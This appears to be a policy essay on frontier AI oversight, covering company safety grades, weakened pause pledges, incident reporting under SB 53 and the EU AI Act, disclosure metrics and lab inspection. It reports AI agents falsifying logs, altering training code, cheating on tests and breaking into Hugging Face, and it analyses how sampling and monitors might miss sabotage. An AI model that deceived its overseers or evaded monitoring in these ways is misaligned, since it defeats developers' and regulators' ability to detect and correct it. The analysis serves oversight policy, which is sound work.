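| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

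These grades measure the quality of a company's practices rather than whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic could therefore come first in the same year that it withdrew its best-known promise, and a company that promised nothing would score badly without breaking any commitment. In their written findings, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. They also found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, telling the institute that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use".

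The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views probably have the most influence on the existential safety grade. Without that grade, Anthropic would score about 2.9, OpenAI between 2.4 and 2.5, and Google DeepMind about 2.2, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The order would be the same and no company would gain as much as a third of a grade point, although strict reviewers may have marked the other areas down too.

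Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need to those models. This may account for some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't explain why the company has no published safety framework.

### Why caution is costly

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause. Pausing costs a company 10 units of profit and reduces the risk of disaster by an amount worth 6 units to each company. A company that pauses alone is therefore 4 units worse off, while its competitor gains 6. If both pause, each gains 12 and loses 10, so both are 2 units better off. But whatever the other company does, each would do better by carrying on.

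These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might promise to pause only if its competitors do the same. Such a promise works if each company can check what the others are doing. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if companies in several countries stop together on terms everyone can verify. None of them has specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

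The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development puts more pressure on the remaining commitments.

Some of the evidence that competition is responsible comes from insiders. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). These accounts are informative but selective, because an executive may prefer to blame competitors and an employee who resigns may be more disillusioned than most.

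Gallagher notes that in July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for enormous training runs would not tolerate the lost returns. Within two years, four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. This fits the prediction well, and a prediction made in advance is better evidence than an explanation offered afterward. But it doesn't exclude Anthropic's other explanation, that early thresholds were badly suited to what companies could measure.

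Anthropic also objects to pausing alone because it expects that a careful developer would then lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. How much that matters depends on how much influence a careful developer has.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that Anthropic's example has influenced other companies a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who care about it take jobs there, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

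There is some evidence that practices spread. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then required frameworks by law. More recently, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei says they have started work and that the White House Accord later recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

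The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. The White House obtained its commitments before Anthropic published its policy, and governments pressed companies for frameworks again at Seoul. Amodei also has a stake in his account of recruitment, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Companies could help settle this by publishing surveys of candidates who declined their offers, along with the dates when they changed their practices.

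Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. His larger objection is that Anthropic's lead also makes others race towards more powerful AI, which isn't worth it if even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Amodei himself thinks that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also accelerates the field.

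If companies copy Anthropic when it adopts a safeguard, they may also copy it when it drops one. One reviewer for the safety index thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The measures that have spread so far, such as published frameworks, risk assessments and filters on particular topics, mostly cost little compared with training a frontier model. The promise to stop training, which would have cost far more, did not last. Publicity also has limits. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. More than half of the companies now take part, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not answer this one.

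### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, appeared in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale. It accuses Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement could escape human control while racing to achieve it first, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

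The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The sale still went ahead and raised over $81 billion.

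Several of Anthropic's other critics also signed the statement, including Tegmark, David Krueger (one of the index's seven reviewers) and Johnston of the Midas Project. The index, the watchdog's complaints and the statement are therefore not independent of one another, although the index ranked Anthropic first.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as charged, but "quietly" does not describe the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. The centre's claim, reported by Constantin, that Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills is harder to assess. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, and Amodei says he fought a federal attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws, but a company can support a bill in public after trying to soften it.

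The dispute over self-improvement is about strategy as much as facts. Amodei denies that his plan means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he now wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This statement has fewer conditions than the promises in the company's current policy, but it includes no test that outsiders could use to judge when Anthropic should have reached that conclusion.

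## What developers must report about internal use

Outsiders could judge a promise like Amodei's more easily if they knew what Anthropic's unreleased models were doing. A reporting duty is the least intrusive way for a government to find out, because no official enters the company and no experiment has to wait for approval. The developer tells an agency what has happened, or how much of its research is now done by AI. The weakness is that the developer usually decides what is worth reporting.

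### From the company to the state

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, engineers at a large Californian developer discover that an unreleased research agent has changed some training code and falsified its activity logs to hide the change. The agent has not injured anyone or reached any system outside the company.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines four kinds. Three require harm that has already happened: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert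 its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsified logs seem to meet every part of this fourth definition except perhaps the increased risk, which the company has to judge for itself.

If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has until March 16, 15 days after the discovery, to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES has to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

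Cal OES must review the report. Cal OES or the attorney general may then send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies, after considering any risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain it through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised totals each year. The act doesn't authorise Cal OES to demand a fuller account. If the engineers learned in April that the agent had also tampered with a safety test, the company could amend its report but wouldn't have to.

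If the company instead decides that the incident does not qualify, Cal OES might still learn of it from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers submit every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. The act's provision on sharing covers incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. An official who read in a summary that agents had taken over most of a company's research would therefore have no clear authority to tell the governor.

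### When an employee reports instead

SB 53 prohibits a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the warning is true but doesn't have to prove it. If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

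Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused.

The main limit is that the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the definition of this group as ambiguous, and objects that the system relies on people willing to risk their careers. An engineer who maintains training code and happens to find the falsified logs might fall outside the group. Outside evaluators seem to be excluded too, since they don't work for the developer. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the group who report violations of SB 53,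 but there may be no violation to report if the company reasonably concluded that the incident didn't qualify.

In one respect, though, the whistleblower rules are broader than the company's reporting duties, because they apply to general-purpose models of any size. A covered employee could warn of a catastrophic danger from an efficient successor below the computation threshold and still be protected, even though the company wouldn't have to report an incident involving that model.

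### Deadlines in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't cover incidents that California's definition leaves out.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days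 after that. European officials therefore receive later findings that officials in California might never see.

The code also covers routine internal use. A signatory's model report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer should report.

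### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

The first real test of these rules came in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, including one it had never released.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the facts known that month with the definition that the three American states share. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deception could apply. The models had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving it, but public accounts did not show whether they had hidden what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability,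 not to provoke deception. The requirement that the incident increase catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the break-in was far from causing mass casualties. The paper concludes that the law arguably required no report.

Evidence of the deception has since become stronger. LawAI, which also published Arnold and Llerena's article, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that some successfully falsified their own transcripts. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

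Their reading is defensible but not the only reasonable one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control and models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both, although on a far smaller scale than the definition requires. One could argue that doing both at once is evidence of increased risk. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that nobody can settle such questions without the details of the incident, which a report is meant to supply.

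OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but it isn't certain that EU law required this either. Of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits, and LawAI thinks this probably means physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds the courts. It is also unclear which models the Act covers, but the case for applying it was stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, went on sale on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that once Sol had brought the incident under the Act, the report had to cover the unreleased model too. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have disputed any duty to report.

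Companies may resolve such doubts in their own favour. LawAI notes that OpenAI apparently did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so news of it would probably have come out whatever OpenAI did. The falsified logs in the earlier example have no victim outside the company who could report them. A reporting duty therefore matters most for harm to a developer's own research, including sabotage of a successor, but the current definitions are least certain to cover that kind of harm.

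### Proposals to widen the duty

California is already reconsidering its law. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September after alarm over the incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and transparency about automated AI R&D (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills lawmakers had drafted. The decision on whether to change the law will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

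OpenAI also wants a broader law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that falsified logs and changed training code while staying inside the company.

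LawAI would instead require a report, even if no harm follows, whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, or someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The 15-day reporting period begins only when a company discovers an incident, so without this requirement it could delay a report indefinitely by not looking for incidents.

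These events are easier to recognise than an increase in catastrophic risk, and LawAI's list suits internal use better than OpenAI's. But it could lead to many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and some of that cheating would count as circumventing controls. Arnold and Llerena suggest short reports for a wide class of events and more onerous ones for a narrower class. For example, a developer might list minor circumventions together every quarter and report separately any that altered training code or a safety test.

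Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions posed by the researcher Stephen Casper, would require the detailed reports to cover what SB 53 leaves out: how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the model had, which safeguards the company had removed, and how long it took to notice and stop the model. These details matter because an escape from a secure container during ordinary work is more alarming than an escape from a badly configured one after strong pressure to succeed, and a "short and plain" statement could describe both in the same words.

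In January 2024, the federal government used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular and permanent, but never finalised it.

Fist and colleagues describe three bills that would now fill part of the gap:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential summaries of internal-use risk, sent to the Department of Commerce, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incidents, so developers might not have to report everything twice.
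- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Here the reportable event is an ability, and no accident has to happen first. But most research agents speed up research because staff ask them to, so a literal reading of "unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case.
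- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

Incident reports still wouldn't reveal a gradual shift of research work from people to AI. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes to address this with a system modelled on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Large developers would file confidential figures on research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. They would be penalised for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

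ARI also sees the filings as a way to find out whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls. The four-day rule is particularly useful for this because a company could go from supervised agents to largely autonomous research between two quarterly filings. The rule's effect would depend on how regulators defined "material", which ARI leaves to later rules.

### Which figures to ask for

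Fist et al. and Charnock et al. both list what developers should disclose. Both lists include how a company divides its computing power, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Fist et al. add changes in research staffing, the sources of recent progress, and researchers' own impressions. Charnock et al. add how long agents work without human direction, which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

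Some of these figures would be much easier to verify than others, assuming that an outsider could see the underlying records.

| Figure | What an outsider could check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for autonomous research | Total use, from cluster logs and bills | Call an experiment human-directed because someone approved the idea |
| Share of AI's changes that people review | Approval records and a sample of reviews | Have staff approve changes without reading them |
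| Time agents work without direction | Times of human messages | Have staff send trivial messages to restart the clock |
| Gap between internal and public models | Scores, by running the same tests on both | Choose tests that both models pass easily, or submit an older internal model |
| Research staff compared with AI use | Payroll and usage records | Move people between research and product teams on paper |
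| AI's contribution to the speed of progress | Little, without repeating the company's experiments | Choose a favourable baseline |

Charnock and colleagues would have developers report the share of their internal inference that runs on internally deployed models. Even if reported accurately, this share can fall while use of those models rises. If it fell from 60% to 50% while total internal inference tripled from 100 units to 300, use of those models would rise from 60 units to 150. A regulator would therefore need the totals as well. Charnock and colleagues would average the share over the month before publication, so a company that knew the month in advance could schedule its heaviest research for a different month. A quarterly average would be harder to manipulate.

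Review rates have a similar problem. If agents make 10,000 changes a week and 20 engineers each spend 35 hours a week reviewing them, the engineers have just over four minutes for each change. The company could truthfully report that people reviewed everything, even if many of the changes were too complicated to understand in that time. ARI tries to prevent this by asking whether reviewers can properly assess the work given its volume and speed, whether they have enough information, and whether they can intervene before anyone uses the result. It would rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check, and use companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI has replaced, only as a supplement.

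Of these measures, the gap between internal and public models best shows how much outsiders are missing, but measuring it requires good tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on two tests of research and programming, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the most capable models may be close to the maximum on both. If two models both score 95%, the test can no longer show which is better at research.

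Fist and colleagues want companies to publish most of this information voluntarily and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how a model should behave. But when reporting is voluntary, each company chooses which figures to publish. Anthropic publishes its engineers' code output and OpenAI its agents' workdays, and the two measures can't be compared. ARI's proposal for compulsory, uniform filings is more convincing on this point, provided the list is short. Computing use, review rates and the gap in ability would be enough to start with, since an inspector could check all three against records.

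### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a breakdown of computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and that naming a model's family could tell competitors about a new pretraining run long before release. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might also do the same, which could speed up the development that disclosure is meant to make safer.

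Their main answer is to give regulators and trusted outsiders sensitive figures in confidence and to give the public summaries, sometimes after a delay. A company could also publish an index instead of its actual totals. In the earlier example, it could set the first quarter's use of internal models at 100 and report 250 for the next, which would show the growth without revealing how many chips it has. Fist and colleagues are less worried about secrecy because they think leading companies in both the US and China already understand most general facts about how AI improves, though they would still protect genuine breakthroughs.

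Security is a better reason for keeping documents private. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an intruder, or a misaligned model that came across it, avoid detection. Regulators need to know which safeguards exist and whether anyone has tested them, but they seldom need the exact rules that trigger an alarm. An agency that collects reports on several companies' unreleased models also becomes an attractive target for spies, which is a good argument for SB 53's limits on access within Cal OES.

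Those limits can go too far. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because these are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on it. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES share reports with federal agencies and other states under equivalent confidentiality rules, and confidentially alert developers that have the same vulnerability. This would protect trade secrets nearly as well as the current rules do, while giving recipients a chance to use the information.

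Companies of this size should be able to manage the paperwork, especially if they already track the figures for their own purposes. Running difficult tests on every internal version would be expensive, so Charnock and colleagues limit them to major updates or 90-day intervals. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. For most incidents, they would accept a brief notice, then a full report once engineers have dealt with the problem.

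A harder objection is that companies can be punished for honest reporting. A company that investigates thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads in a confidential report. The EU code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and shielding those who report from sanctions, as in aviation. Full immunity would be too generous if a company had ignored an obvious danger, but a regulator could reasonably treat a prompt report as evidence of good faith and reserve its harshest response for incidents that a company concealed.

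## What day-to-day government oversight would require

Reports are more useful when someone can check them against a company's records, and neither California nor New York has set up an independent way to do that. Inspection would fill the gap. Its opponents reply that useful inspection would put officials inside the laboratory every day. Their full argument goes like this:

1. The risks of autonomy and self-improvement arise in daily research, while agents write code, start training runs and test other models.
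2. Outsiders could see these risks only if they had continuous access to that work.
3. Continuous access would cost too much, damage research or security, or break the law.
4. The companies already have this access.
5. Governments should therefore leave the early stages to the companies and regulate at release.

Hardly anyone defends all of this, but many defend parts of it. A Hoover Institution working paper on regulating AI aims only to ensure that whoever leads the field does so with "some transparency and accountability". Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal to regulate companies instead of models, comes closer to the conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He calls trusting the companies with the details "the best option on the table", because he doubts that officials could write standards better than current practice. But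 he also wants outside bodies to verify that companies follow their own safety plans, so even he would not leave the early stages entirely to them.

The claim about daily research is largely right. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an agent that tampered with its successor would probably do so during ordinary work. But before an agent starts, people decide how well to isolate it, which systems it may change, which safeguards to remove and who will monitor it. These decisions are far fewer than the actions agents take, and most of them leave a written record. An official can therefore check many of the conditions that make an accident likely without being present when one happens.

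### What an inspector would need to see

Some of the evidence is much more sensitive than the rest. This ranking, from least to most intrusive, reflects trade secrets, the risk of theft and staff privacy.

| Material | What it could show | What it would expose | A less intrusive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | How large each run is, and which models helped to build which | Methods and data, if the inspector sees every setting | Dates, total computation and test results |
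| Agent logs | Whether agents evaded monitoring, altered safety tests or exceeded their permissions | Code and research ideas | A sample, read on the company's premises |
| Experiment plans | What the company will try next, and whether anyone considered the risks | Future strategy | Plans only for experiments that give agents new permissions |
| Model weights | What the model can do in an outsider's own tests | The whole model, if someone steals a copy | Tests on the company's computers, with no copy leaving |
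| Staff discussions | Whether managers ignored a warning | Private opinions, legal advice and half-formed ideas | Interviews, with messages only where there is a specific suspicion |

Agent logs give inspectors the most evidence relative to how much they intrude on staff. The logs record what a model did, and machines write most of the text in them, so reading them affects employees' privacy much less than reading employees' messages would. As agents take over more of the research, the logs will contain more of what inspectors need, which will make inspection less intrusive for staff but greatly increase the amount to read.

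An inspector seldom needs a copy of a model's weights, because testing the model on the company's own machines answers most questions about its abilities. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights, but a copy in a government building gives thieves a second target. An agency that held a copy would need all the protections that Kwon and Casper list for a highly capable internal model, including computers with no connection to the internet, special hardware to stop anyone extracting the weights, and checks on every supplier.

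Some checks require no access to research. Fist and colleagues describe meters that record how much power a data centre draws. Training usually uses more power than running a finished model and produces large peaks as thousands of chips work in step. A meter might therefore reveal a big training run that a company had not declared. It could not show whether a person or an AI had designed the run, and a company could disguise training as running a model, or the reverse, though probably at some cost.

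### Watching everything, checking milestones and taking samples

"Continuous access" can mean that a company constantly records its agents' work or that an official constantly watches it. Only the second requires a permanent government presence in the research. Kwon and Casper describe options ranging from continuous logging, in which the company keeps records of model changes, tests and incidents for later audit, to periodic visits by a regulator. With good logs, an inspector visiting in March can examine what an agent did in January.

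Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, seven days a week, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check the log of each task. Checking every log would take 5,000 hours a day. If each reviewer can do 30 hours of careful reading a week, the agency would need about 1,170 reviewers for this company and more than 5,800 for five companies of the same size. Checking a random 1% of the logs would take 50 hours a day, or 350 hours a week, so the agency would need 12 reviewers for one company and 60 for five.

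Reviewers can measure common problems well with a sample this small, but they are much less likely to find rare ones. If agents break a rule in 3% of tasks, the reviewers will see about three cases a day and soon have a reliable estimate. If *k* of the 10,000 tasks involve sabotage, the chance that the day's sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99^*k*. That chance is 63% with 100 such tasks a day, but only 1% with one a day, in which case the reviewers would have a 26% chance of drawing a case within a month. They would still have to recognise it, and skilful sabotage might look like an ordinary programming error.

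Reviewers could do better by choosing which tasks to read. Perhaps only 200 of the 10,000 tasks change training code, safety tests or the monitoring system. Reading half of those would also take 50 hours, but each dangerous task among them would have a 50% chance of review instead of 1%. Reviewers would still need some random checks, since an agent could hide a harmful change in a task that appeared to be about something else. They would also need logs that agents can't edit, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, and even a careful reading of false records wouldn't show what the agents did.

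Milestone checks would need even fewer staff. Inspectors could visit before a model's first internal use, when agents gain permission to change training code or reach the internet, or when a company weakens its monitoring. If a company had 12 of these events a year and each occupied four inspectors for two weeks, the work would total 96 weeks, or about two full-time staff. However, a model that changes a little every day may become much more capable between visits. The sample would help to cover those periods, so the two methods work better together. Using both would take about 14 people for each company in this example.

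AI could reduce how much human reviewers have to read. Fist and colleagues describe an "AI inspector", a trusted system that examines a company's sensitive records, reports only a minimal answer such as whether the company broke an agreement, and then wipes its memory. They also describe automatic spot checks, in which a machine repeats a small part of a data centre's work to check that it matches what the company declared. Neither method is ready. A company could prepare its records to fool the AI inspector, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. For now, AI could sort logs for human reviewers, as long as the model sorting them is not itself under inspection.

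The sample also has to grow with the agents' output. If that output rose tenfold to 100,000 tasks a day, the same 12 reviewers would see only 0.1% of it. A law that fixed the number of inspectors would therefore weaken as automation increased. A law that required inspectors to review a minimum share of the riskiest tasks would weaken less, but the agency's budget would have to grow with the work.

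### Inspectors in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably comes closest to a permanent government presence inside private companies. It expanded its use of resident inspectors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it has normally kept at least two at each nuclear power plant. The operator must give them an office and "unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. The NRC limits how many years inspectors can spend at a plant so that they don't become too close to its staff. Inspectors check samples of the operator's work rather than watching every job, and they call in specialists for particular subjects. No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since, though better equipment and the industry's own reviews also contributed to this.

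In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site. Photographs from two years earlier showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but nobody at the NRC had understood what they meant.

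An inspector of AI research would find signs like these even harder to interpret. A reactor's licence sets numerical limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, and the operator wants the reactor to behave the same way every day. There are no agreed equivalent limits for a research agent, and its developer is trying to change how it behaves.

Banking supervision is a better match, because examiners deal with digital records, fast-changing products and a few very large companies. Federal examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and they keep standing teams at the largest banks. One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost about $6.2 billion. The bank had left important figures about that trading out of its regular reports,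 so the examiners did not know where to look despite their access.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 for a different reason. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had found many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, and 31 of their warnings were still open when it collapsed.

There is also evidence that supervision works. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of how supervisors spent their time to compare similar banks. Banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had less volatile results, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This counts against the idea that close oversight must hold a company back. However, bank examiners have shared accounting rules, safety margins measured in dollars and hundreds of past failures to learn from, and inspectors of AI research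 would have none of these at first.

Drug regulation offers a model for deciding when oversight should begin. A company can usually invent and screen molecules without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it must submit a detailed plan before it first gives a new drug to people. The FDA can stop the trial, and the company must report within seven days any unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. The agency inspects very few trial sites; the health department's inspector general estimated that it visited about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005.

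Inspectors can still catch serious fraud if they choose the right sites to visit. In 2002, FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, which had more than 24,000 participants, and found fabricated data. But a few months later the agency presented the trial to its outside advisers without telling them about the problem.

A comparable rule for AI might apply only when an agent first gains access to systems outside its container. The comparison is weaker once research is under way, because a drug trial follows a written plan for months or years, while AI researchers may change their plans several times a day. Reviewing every experiment in advance would therefore be unworkable.

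Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries whose research is itself dangerous. They focused mostly on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly, as harm from AI might. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, submit their staff to security checks and admit inspectors, sometimes without notice, but no official is present for the daily work. This system did not prevent the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah from sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, while staff wrongly believed they had killed the samples.

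In all of these industries, governments oversee dangerous work by checking part of it, which undermines the claim that they would need to see everything an AI company does. When oversight failed, officials often had the crucial information or could have asked for it, but they misread it or did not act. More access alone would not prevent such failures in AI oversight, because inspectors would also need the expertise to understand what they saw and the authority to make a company respond.

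### What the Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, covers businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to admit a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made such a warrant fairly easy to get. An agency can get one without suspecting the business of anything, by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general, neutral plan, such as a schedule that covers every large AI developer twice a year.

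Inspectors can sometimes enter a business without a warrant if its industry is "closely regulated". In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make clear to owners what to expect and limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

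*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made this exception look narrow. A Los Angeles ordinance had let police examine hotels' guest registers on demand. The Court struck it down because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court also noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard.

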